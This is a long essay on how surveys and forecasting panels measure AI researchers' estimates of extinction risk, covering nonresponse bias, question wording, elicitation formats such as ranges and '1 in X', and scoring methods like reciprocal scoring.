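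A bored respondent could also avoid thinking about this question by putting 20% in each of its five boxes, which the analysts would record as a 20% chance of something like extinction. But the medians among academics, from best outcome to worst, were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, so most of them evidently gave the boxes some thought, though a minority may not have.

Other parts of the survey give a rough idea of how many people answered carelessly. About 200 of some 2,750 respondents, or 7%, said AI was less likely to reach a technical milestone by a later year than by an earlier one. This is logically impossible, because if AI can fold laundry by 2033, it has also reached that milestone by 2043. Grace and colleagues also noticed suspiciously many answers of 0% and 100% to a question about the causes of AI progress, which they attributed to misunderstanding. Careless answers aren't the same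 as token ones, but a similar rate of token answers would move the headline shares by only a few percentage points.

The three extinction questions are more reassuring. People could skip these, which takes even less effort than typing a 5, yet about 95% of respondents answered one. Unless many of them didn't notice they could leave the box empty, most were willing to give a figure, though it may not have been a considered one. AI Impacts suspects that many of the people who wrote 0% or 1% had a probability far below 1% in mind, but points out that this wouldn't affect a median of 5%.

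### Other surveys, other gaps

ESPAI's 96% is not typical of every survey. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) wrote to 2,652 authors from two leading conferences in 2019, and 524 (20%) replied. Of those 524, 214 (41%) gave no forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. They can't all be counted as refusers, because some never had the chance to answer. A technical error had removed questions from part of the sample, and the team had to send out a corrected version months later.

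If the people who avoid such questions are mainly sceptics, a survey that loses more of them should report a higher risk. Zhang's survey lost more, but its median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in every published round of ESPAI. This is weak evidence, because Zhang's team asked about a slightly different kind of machine in a survey that also covered ethics and immigration. Still, it counts against the idea that the worry in these surveys comes mainly from sceptics dropping out.

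Field's (2025) survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked respondents how far they agreed with statements about AI, but didn't ask for a probability. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 111 replied and 87 continued into the last third of the survey. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Field warns that people interested in AI safety may have been keener to reply than sceptics. He also invited safety researchers from his own fellowship programme, and they made up most of the 9% of his sample who worked on safety.

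On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average response to the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks was 3.13. Without the 9% who were safety researchers, who averaged 1.57, it would have been about 3.3, which is still close to neutral. Many sceptics evidently did answer Field's survey, perhaps because agreeing with a statement is easier than inventing a percentage.

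The largest of these surveys also had the lowest response rate. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) questioned more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI, although a larger group mentioned the control or alignment of advanced systems. This doesn't contradict ESPAI, because a researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still worry more about disinformation, which she can already observe.

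AI Impacts criticises the survey because only 4% of those invited responded and the team doesn't seem to have reported any attempt to measure nonresponse bias. The second criticism is more serious, because the lower response rate makes little difference by itself. By the formula, the bias is the gap between those who answer and those who don't, multiplied by 0.96 for a 4% response rate and by 0.85 for ESPAI's 15%, so the same gap produces a bias only about an eighth larger. AI Impacts runs ESPAI, a rival survey, though that doesn't make its criticism wrong.

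The table puts the surveys side by side.

| Survey | Response rate | What researchers said |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 31% | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome 18% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20% | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome 7% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 round | 15% | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome 9% |
| Field | 10% | 77% want technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks |
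| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4% | 3% name existential risk as their main worry |

Respondents aren't more worried in the surveys with lower response rates. The samples and questions differ too much for the table to prove that refusal causes no bias, but if sceptics were consistently much less likely to respond, the table would probably show some sign of it.

### A hall at Harvard and a private summit

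Selection can have a large effect when people take part because of the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a Harvard event about existential risk from AI. Before the event, they answered a question adapted from ESPAI, and their average probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among ESPAI's researchers. Small changes to the wording, a multiple-choice format and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the difference, but more of it is probably because these people had chosen to spend their free time on the subject.

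A February 2026 survey of safety leaders has a similar problem, and its organisers also acknowledged that people who join this field have mostly already concluded that the risks are serious. Before a summit for leaders of work on existential risk, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question covered every cause, not only AI, so the median isn't strictly a P(doom).

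The organisers published only the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. Others may have given a number but refused to make it public, a form of declining that most surveys don't have. It is hard to guess whether this raises or lowers the median. Someone who privately believes 90% might fear the reaction that Hubinger got, while someone at 2% might not want to seem out of place among colleagues devoting their careers to the problem. Even the published answers don't all refer to the same outcome, since one participant put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

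ESPAI's respondents resemble neither of these groups. Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Suppose that all of them took part because they were worried, that each gave at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes, and that the true population contains no such people. Removing them cuts the share giving at least 10% from 38% to 31%, and the share giving at least 5% from 57.8% to 53%. Adding AI Impacts' 10% of hostile refusers lowers the latter share to just under half. Both pessimistic assumptions are therefore needed to remove the majority giving at least 5%, and a few enthusiasts can't explain why a third of respondents are worried.

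### The likely direction of the error

Surveys of AI researchers probably overstate their P(doom) somewhat. Dreyfus, who refused to take part, was a sceptic, and so was the scientist who refused Arnell's team and told them that a collapse of the Atlantic circulation wasn't a serious risk. People who work on AI safety are enthusiastic about ESPAI, and a few have written to check that interested colleagues had received their invitations. There is no comparable evidence that large numbers of frightened researchers refuse to take part.

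Other errors would make the survey's estimates too low. Researchers with Asian degrees gave higher probabilities and responded less often. People who avoid thinking about extinction because it might oblige them to act, as Gowers did for a time, may also ignore a survey about the future of AI. If Coxon is right that senior people in AI companies hide their fears in public, some of them may not trust a promise of anonymity. However, the survey's industry respondents were no less worried than its academics.

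*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises another possibility, that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. This would make forecasts of human-level AI too early. The effect of this optimism on P(doom) is unclear, since someone who expects very powerful machines may expect great benefits, great dangers or both.

A reasonable guess is that about 30% of the researchers ESPAI contacted in 2023 would have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% of those who responded. The true share could easily be 25% or 40%. A share below 15% would be surprising, because worried researchers would then have had to be more than three times as likely as others to reply to an email that didn't mention their worry. It is much less certain whether a majority would have given at least a 5% chance.

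Question wording causes errors at least as large as these. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% in the question with five boxes, but respondents who also got the first extinction question gave an average of 16.2% on that question. Both questions were in the same survey, and almost no one dropped out between them. The definition of catastrophe can matter even more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic.

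The age of the data may be a bigger problem than refusal. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the year by which researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but seems not to have published the results yet. When AlexChalk asked for something more recent in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace replied in July 2025 that the results should be out soon. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers to represent AI researchers.

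A smaller survey could be better. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* estimates that ESPAI paid its respondents about $138,000 in 2023, and proposes inviting a random 4,000 people and offering them $100 each. The same money would pay for about 1,380 replies, a response rate of 35%. If 38% of those respondents again gave at least 10%, the share among everyone invited would be between 13% and 78%, which is narrower than 5.7% to 90.7% but still very wide. AI Impacts also thinks that paying some people much more than $50 would help measure the bias.

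Following up a small random sample of non-respondents could achieve more. If the team kept contacting 200 of them and 70% eventually answered, the unknown share would fall to 30% of the missing 85%, or about a quarter of everyone invited. Apart from sampling error, the range would then be about 25 points wide instead of 85. When Müller and Bostrom tried this with 28 people, 11% answered.

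## Which question formats get an answer from reluctant experts?

Following up with people who ignored a survey helps only if they are willing to answer the question. Baruch Fischhoff, who ran the experiment on cars that wouldn't start, argues in *Communicating Uncertainty* (*Issues in Science and Technology*) that experts have understandable reasons for not wanting to express their uncertainty, and that knowing those reasons can help us find better ways to ask. Anonymity might reassure a researcher who saw what happened to Hubinger, but it wouldn't get a number from Hassabis, who says he has none to give.

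### Seven boxes at Harvard

The smallest change is to let people tick a range instead of filling in an empty box. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, the speaker at the Harvard event, did this for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They offered seven answers to ESPAI's extinction question: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Each range had a label in words, from "very unlikely or impossible" to "near certain". People then rated their confidence on a five-point scale that started at "pure guess".

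About 180 people attended, and 129 filled in the survey before the talk. That is a high response rate, but it can't be attributed to the bins, because nobody was asked to write in a number for comparison. Kestin and Soares chose bins to make the survey easy for a general audience, not to persuade people who object to giving numbers. The confidence question may help more with those people, because it lets them answer while saying they have little confidence in the answer. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, only 17% were very or completely confident before the talk.

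These bins lose information where AI researchers disagree most. The lowest one covers both 0.01% and 4%, which differ by a factor of 400, and ESPAI's usual median of 5% is its upper limit. To calculate an average, Kestin and Soares treated every answer in a bin as its midpoint, so "under 5%" became 2.5%. If half of a sample chose that bin and meant 0.01%, the average would be about 1.2 percentage points too high.

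Bins can also influence answers, because people seem to assume that the middle of the list is typical. In a German experiment published in 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. When the options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours. When the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", 38% did. The middle of the Harvard list was 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip", and the median attendee chose it before the talk. Many who chose it probably meant it, but a researcher with no clear opinion might choose it too. Finer bins at the bottom, such as "between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000", would separate LeCun from people who are merely calm, but would presumably also lower the answers of the undecided.

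### Agreeing with a sentence

Surveys can also ask experts whether they agree with a statement, which doesn't require them to give a probability. In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They asked whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. Respondents who didn't want to take a side could say that they weren't well enough informed, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to say. A blank answer to a question asking for a percentage wouldn't have shown which of these reasons applied.

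The result is useful historical evidence that many people in a mainstream field took the danger seriously before today's systems existed. It can't be turned into a P(doom), because someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% could both call a catastrophe plausible, while someone who puts it at 5% but reads "plausible" more strictly might not.

Kestin and Soares asked the same people for a probability and for their view of a statement, and the results show how much the two measures can differ. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Since 43% put the risk below 40%, most of that less worried group must have agreed too. After the talk, the average probability had risen from 50.5% to 56.9%, while agreement, already near its maximum, had risen to 96%. About 70% of American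 voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

Asking experts to sign a statement has clearly worked with one reluctant expert. Hassabis signed that statement in 2023, two years before he told Fridman that he had no P(doom).

### "Were you rounding?"

A survey can allow ranges without encouraging everyone to give one. For *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022) added questions about dementia to a large survey of older Americans. The interviewer first asked for the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the respondent would develop dementia, and then whether that answer was exact, or rounded or approximate. If it was exact, the interviewer moved on. Otherwise, the interviewer asked for the chance again, this time without rounding, and said that a range such as "between 30 and 40 percent" was acceptable.

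When people insisted that they didn't know, the interviewer instead asked whether they felt uncertain about the chances or meant something else, and invited the uncertain ones to give a range.

The economists analysed answers from 1,255 people. Of these, 35% said their first number was exact, and another 14% had rounded but could give a precise figure when pressed. The largest group, 47%, had no precise probability, and most of them gave a range instead. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and at least a tenth of the ranges covered 80 points or more. About 30% of the people with imprecise probabilities gave a range that didn't include their first number, which is the only answer an ordinary survey would have recorded.

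Two other results suggest this approach might work with AI researchers. Better-educated people were more likely to hold imprecise probabilities, so scientists might welcome the chance to give a range. People also gave fewer imprecise answers about nursing homes and care insurance when they could assume that they would or wouldn't get dementia. Similarly, a researcher who can't give a single probability of extinction may be able to give one assuming governments pass no new laws.

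But Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari's method improved the answers of people who were already cooperating. The older Americans belonged to a survey that had asked for percentages for years, and only 4% gave answers that the researchers couldn't classify. Kriegler's team got intervals from climate experts, which is closer to what an AI survey would need, but it didn't ask a comparison group for single figures either.

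### When 50% means "no idea"

Some people who have no probability in mind will write one anyway, most often 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) noticed unusually many answers of 50% in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. In two studies, they traced the excess to forms that left a blank box for the answer. People who had no idea thought "fifty-fifty" and wrote 50. The excess disappeared when the form showed an explicit scale of possible answers.

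An analyst who has only the old data can try to correct it. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) presents a method for redistributing the excess 50% answers. As a rough illustration, suppose 20 people in a hundred answer 50%, while only four answer 40% and four answer 60%. If the true opinions form a fairly smooth curve, about 16 of the 20 answers of 50% are probably not estimates.

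After someone gives a probability, it is safer to ask whether they think it is a good estimate or don't know the chances. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) did this in *Measuring risk perceptions*, with 1,020 people who had judged their chances of living or dying in the next ten years. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) compared ways of answering. People who were good with numbers and people who weren't both rated a visual linear scale highest, and answers on visual scales seemed slightly more valid than those in an empty box.

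The dementia survey suggests that researchers should not delete every answer of 50%. Of the 233 people who started with that answer, 48% ended with an imprecise probability, so about half could give a precise one. Those who gave ranges gave no wider ones than people who had started with other numbers. Perhaps 50% is a believable estimate for dementia in old age but not for breast cancer. Zero was the unusual answer, since 73% of the people who gave it said it was exact.

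In an AI survey, answers of 50% that mean "no idea" would distort the average much more than the median. Suppose one in twenty of the people who answered ESPAI's first extinction question gave such an answer. Without them, the average would fall from 16.2% to 14.4%. The median of 5% would barely move, because it depends on how many people answered above 5%, not how far above.

An explicit "don't know" box would capture some of these people, but it can also lose usable answers. In 2002, Jon Krosnick and colleagues analysed nine experiments on such options and found that they appealed most to people who were less educated or were putting in little effort, and that leaving them out didn't make the remaining answers any worse. Some people who tick "don't know" evidently do have an opinion and would rather not work it out. Those experiments covered ordinary households, though, and a scientist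 who objects to a number on principle is declining for a reason other than lack of effort.

### Lottery tickets and cancer specialists

An expert can also reveal a probability without naming it, by comparing two gambles. Suppose an interviewer asks a doctor to choose between two imaginary tickets. One pays £100 if a patient's tumour has spread, and the other pays £100 if a wheel stops on its red part, which covers 30% of the wheel. If she prefers the ticket on the tumour, she must think the chance of spread is above 30%. The interviewer then enlarges the red part until she has no preference, and takes the share of the wheel it covers as her probability.

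*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) describes trying several question formats with two Dutch cancer specialists who had little experience of putting their knowledge into numbers. The specialists often found lotteries hard to imagine because the situations were rare or unethical, and the method was far too slow for a model that needed almost 3,000 probabilities. They also struggled when asked how many patients out of a hundred would have some feature, because the cancer was so rare that they couldn't picture a hundred such patients. When asked to mark probabilities on a line from 0 to 1, they were tempted to space their marks attractively.

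The team described each case in plain language and put a scale of words and numbers beside it. "Fifty-fifty" was near 50%, "uncertain" near 25% and "improbable" near 15%. The two specialists were comfortable with this and gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. The less sure they were, the more they thought in words, and they used the words on the scale to find a position. But oncologists hardly ever tell a patient that something is impossible, so the two specialists took "improbable" to mean 5% or less, well below its place on the scale.

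This is good evidence that a better scale can help people who find numbers awkward. We can learn little from it about people who reject numbers, because both doctors had already spent about two years helping to build the model.

A lottery ticket on human extinction is even harder to imagine than one on a tumour, because nobody would be alive to collect the prize. But the interviewer can leave out the prize and ask whether extinction by AI this century is more or less likely than drawing the only red ball from a bag of 100. If the expert says "more", the interviewer can ask again with ten of the 100 balls red. An expert who then says "less" has given a range of 1–10% without stating a percentage. LeCun volunteered an answer of this kind when he compared doom with nuclear war, and so did Hinton when he called it silly to say 1%.

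### One in fifteen million

Comparisons with familiar risks can change the answer enormously. The best-known case is the survey of college graduates that titotal cites. The economist Ezra Karger and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, questioned 912 graduates for a report published in 2023. They first asked for the probabilities of extinction from AI and from any cause as percentages. They then asked for them as "1 in X", alongside ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be president (1 in 10 million).

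| Human extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" with examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The experiment changed both the form of the number and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered, and both could have. The percentages people see in weather forecasts and election polls are usually between 5 and 95, while they usually see "1 in X" in discussions of lotteries. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people also find a risk less worrying when it is written as "5%" than as "1 in 20". Someone who just wants to express "very unlikely" might therefore settle for 1% in one format but choose a probability much lower than 1 in 100 in the other.

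Karger suspected that the examples were influencing people's answers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), he described a follow-up in which his team removed the least likely examples. Several people then chose the lowest probability still on the list. He said they may have been badly calibrated, or they may have been choosing whatever number would convey that the risk was tiny.

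Examples don't always push estimates down. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct answer of about 1 in 50,000. One good guess doesn't prove much, but researchers can use questions like this, which have known answers, to test which format makes people more accurate.

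There is no such answer for extinction, but the lower figure can be checked for plausibility. A chance of 1 in 15 million by 2100, spread over about 77 years, is roughly 1 in 1.2 billion per year. A species facing only that risk would last about a billion years on average, whereas mammal species typically last about a million. Humans are cleverer and more widespread than most mammals, but they have also built nuclear weapons. The median answer in the second format was therefore probably much too low, though this doesn't show that 5% is right.

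### What researchers mean by 5%

If the same thing happens with AI researchers, ESPAI's median of 5% might reflect a belief closer to one in a million. Grace responds in AI Impacts' FAQ that someone who believes 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. She also points to the many people who answered 10% or 50%, since those answers are hard to explain if 5% is just a clumsy way of writing almost nothing.

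A median can collapse even when few of the people at or above it change their answers, so the collapse of the graduates' 5% median in Karger's study doesn't necessarily refute Grace's first argument. Suppose five of eleven people say 1% and the other six say 5% or more. The median is the sixth-lowest answer, which is 5%. If the five cautious people and one of the others switch to 1 in 15 million after seeing the examples, the median falls by a factor of 750,000, although five of the six people who said 5% or more haven't changed their minds. Grace could therefore be right about most people who write 5%, and to find out we would need to see how each person's answer changed.

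ESPAI's median is fragile in the same way. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If about one in seven of them meant a minuscule chance, the median would fall below 5%. Grace's second argument better supports the finding that 38% gave at least 10%, since writing 20% to mean one in a million would be a stranger mistake than writing 5%.

She adds that, as far as she knew in 2025, nobody had reproduced Karger's result, and that the lower answers might not be more reliable. She argues that if the effect were common and lasting, people who think hard about AI risk would often cut their estimates sharply when they came across other rare events. Yet ESPAI respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. That last argument is fairly weak, because worrying about AI is one reason people think about it. Still, researchers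 who already have an opinion are probably harder to sway with a list of examples.

In November 2025 a critic cited the 750,000-fold gap in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post about one of the institute's later studies. One of that study's authors replied that the gap was a problem of measuring low probabilities and shouldn't be confused with the general effect of wording. If so, the problem mostly affects people who think the risk is tiny, and a survey of AI researchers would include some who think that and some who don't.

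By Karger's September 2024 interview, his institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. A proper test would randomly divide AI researchers into four groups, answering in percentages or as "1 in X", each with or without examples. The examples should include common risks as well as rare ones. Until someone runs this test, 5% is best read as meaning a few per cent for most of the people who said it.

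### Secrecy, money and a coin

Anonymity and payment change the incentive to answer without changing the question. Payment suits busy people such as Mitchell, who ignored her ESPAI invitation because it meant more work. Reminders may matter as much. In 2022, AI Impacts got response rates of 8–9% from test invitations and about 17% after several reminders. But a reminder or $50 can only get people to take the survey. Someone who thinks P(doom) is meaningless might well enter an arbitrary number, such as 5, to collect the money.

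Paying for accuracy would discourage careless answers, but nobody could be paid after extinction. Karger's team tested a way around this in an experiment with 1,500 members of the public. One group forecast near-term events without being paid for accuracy, another was paid for accuracy, and a third was paid for predicting what a panel of superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one. A researcher who has no P(doom) could still predict her colleagues' answers, but an analyst mustn't record that prediction as her own P(doom).

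A promise of anonymity helps only if people believe it, and employees of AI companies may not. Researchers can instead use a variant of a method that the statistician Stanley Warner devised in 1965. Each person privately tosses a coin. On heads they answer "yes", whatever they think. On tails they answer truthfully whether they put the risk at 10% or more. Nobody can be sure what one person's "yes" means, because the coin may have landed heads. If 69% of the group say "yes", about 50 points of that come from the coin, and the other 19 come from the half who answered truthfully. So about 38% of the group put the risk at 10% or more.

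The coin makes the estimate of that share less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points for a direct question and 2.9 with the coin. That loss of precision is worth accepting if the coin makes frightened people willing to take part.

### One question with four answers

A better extinction question could combine several of these methods. It might read: "Suppose AI companies keep their present methods and governments pass no new laws. What is the probability that AI causes the death of every human being before 2100?" Respondents could enter a number, enter a range, tick "I have a view but will not state it", or tick "I have no view".

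When someone types 5, the form would display "5%, or 1 in 20" and ask whether they meant exactly that. Anyone who meant a far smaller number could notice the mistake without being steered by a list of examples. People who were rounding could change their answer to a range. Suppose 1,000 researchers respond, and the analyst wants to know how many put the risk at 5% or more. The figures in the table are invented.

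| Answer | People | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| A number | 480 | 260 are at 5% or more, 220 are below |
| A range | 300 | 110 are entirely at 5% or more, 90 are entirely below, 100 have a range that includes both |
| "I have a view but will not state it" | 90 | Each has an estimate, which could be on either side |
| "I have no view" | 130 | There is no estimate to collect |

The percentage should exclude the 130 people without a view, which leaves 870. Of these, 43% put the risk at 5% or more, 36% put it below 5%, 11% gave a range spanning 5%, and 10% had a view but didn't share it. So at least 43% believe the risk is 5% or more, and the share could be as high as 64% if everyone in the last two groups does too.

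Suppose the same people instead have to type a number into an empty box before they can continue. The 90 secretive ones close the survey, the 130 without a view type 5 to get past the question, and the 100 whose range spans 5% type its midpoint (about 10 for a range of 1–20%). The analyst would report that 600 out of 910 people, or 66%, put the risk at 5% or more, which exceeds the highest share consistent with what they believe.

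Each way of declining would need its own follow-up. Survey designers could offer the coin to the 90 people who have a view but keep it secret. They could ask the 130 people without a view whether they had never thought about the question or had concluded, as Hassabis might, that nobody has the evidence to answer it. Those who had reached that conclusion could then compare the probability of extinction with that of drawing a red ball, and some would probably find, like Hinton, that they can rule out very low values.

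If Krosnick's findings apply to scientists, some who would have given a considered number will choose one of the extra options because it takes less effort. An analyst could check by giving the old form to a randomly chosen half of the sample. If the new form mainly reduces answers of exactly 5% and 50%, it has probably removed token answers. If it reduces answers like 3%, 12% and 30% just as much, it is losing considered ones too.

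We don't know whether such a form would get answers from people who now refuse. None of these studies set out to measure refusal. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, van der Gaag's doctors took part willingly, and Karger's graduates answered in both formats. ESPAI would be an awkward place to measure refusal, because many people never open the survey and so would never see the new format.

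The experiment therefore has to start by varying the invitation. Half of the emails could say, without mentioning extinction, that nobody will have to give a number they don't believe in. Sending each version to 3,000 people would very likely be enough to detect a rise in the response rate from 15% to 18%.

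## Can forecasting panels supply the missing numbers?

However well a survey words its question about extinction, no one could check the answers if extinction happened. Forecasting panels try to get round this by also asking the same people many smaller questions, some of which will have known answers within a few years. Karger's Forecasting Research Institute runs the best-known panels.

### Four months of argument

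The institute's first large attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts, including 32 AI specialists, and 89 superforecasters. Its 172 questions covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other threats, with deadlines ranging from less than three years away to 2100.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of either experts or superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, each team read a summary of another team's reasoning. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

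Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will come that could prove them wrong. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

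That may be right, but the sceptics didn't move either, and they were just as safe from embarrassment. Some participants gave more ordinary explanations. The two groups had been forecasting for months by the time they met, and they had to argue in written comment threads, where people rarely change their minds. About 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters had also dropped out, leaving only around 40 experts.

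### A gold medal at 2.3%

The tournament started to produce the track records that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the early results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

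If we treat each group as a single forecaster, that result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. This is far stronger evidence than we would get from surviving until 2036, but it is only evidence about who understands AI progress. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. People who did well on the short-run questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly. The tournament's track records therefore don't yet help us choose between 3% and 0.38%.

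Part of the trouble was the choice of questions. Worried and unworried participants gave similar answers to many of the short-run questions, so the results can't show which group is right about 2100. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. They chose 75 whose answers ought to change what people believe about the risk.

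Even a well-chosen question can't change a confident person's mind much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people, in which the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Suppose a sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% gives a warning sign a 10% chance of appearing by 2030. If the sign appears, her estimate can't consistently rise above 1.2%, because 10% of 1.2% is 0.12%. The two groups looked for the questions that would bring them closest together, and they expected one of the best to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

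### Anna, Bob and Charlie

The institute has another method for questions that no event will ever settle. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary tournaments work badly for questions about extinction, and recommends scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes how organisers split skilled forecasters into two separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth does best by working hard too and reporting their own best guess.

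The method can also reward forecasters for not doing the work. Karger and Monrad's team imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. If everyone expects the others to answer 0, nobody gains by doing the work. The team's solution is to include someone, such as Anna, who always works hard, and to make sure Bob and Charlie know this, so that they can win only by doing the work too.

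The tournament's participants had four months to think about AI, and their estimates still differed by a factor of eight. This is a problem for using forecasting panels to supply the missing numbers, because that solution assumes that people who think hard will reach the same answer.

The method also gives panellists a reason to hide unusual opinions. A panellist who believes the risk is 20%, but expects the other group's median to be 1%, will earn more by writing 1%. The team replies that forecasters with strong records aren't biased enough to make this worthwhile, and that big groups will find most of the relevant facts. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But the dispute about AI is mostly between people who have read the same arguments and disagree about how good they are.

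Scoring by agreement did well in the team's experiment with members of the public, though it did slightly worse than scoring by outcomes on a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates. But the questions concerned things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases less than four weeks ahead. Superforecasters were good at such questions, so predicting their answers brought people closer to the truth. Nobody knows whether copying superforecasters on extinction would do the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the tournament's best predictors of other people's views gave lower estimates of the risk. This suggests that worried people misjudge their colleagues' views, but it doesn't show that their estimates of the risk from AI are wrong.

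### Twenty-three per cent of what?

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will run until 2028. More than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer a new set of questions roughly every month. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies.

The first results, published in November 2025, contained a mistake that came from scoring by agreement. Panellists had estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress", the fastest of three scenarios, as the best description of what had happened. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute announced as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030.

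The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* uses an election to show that a predicted share isn't a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning. In a comment, the critic who wrote the post imagined asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular Icelandic volcano has erupted. The true share will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not should presumably write 100%.

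Two panellists could both have written 23% and meant very different things. One might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and so give it no chance of being the majority's choice. The other might see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that no one will, and give the average. A third panellist with the same beliefs as the second might give the most likely result, which is 0%.

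One of the report's authors at first defended calling the answers probabilities, on the grounds that the institute can reward accurate predictions of the panel's later votes. After further argument, in which titotal played a large part, the institute changed its wording by 2 December. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the error quickly and honestly, but the episode shows how easily the indirect questions that panels rely on can lead to a wrong headline.

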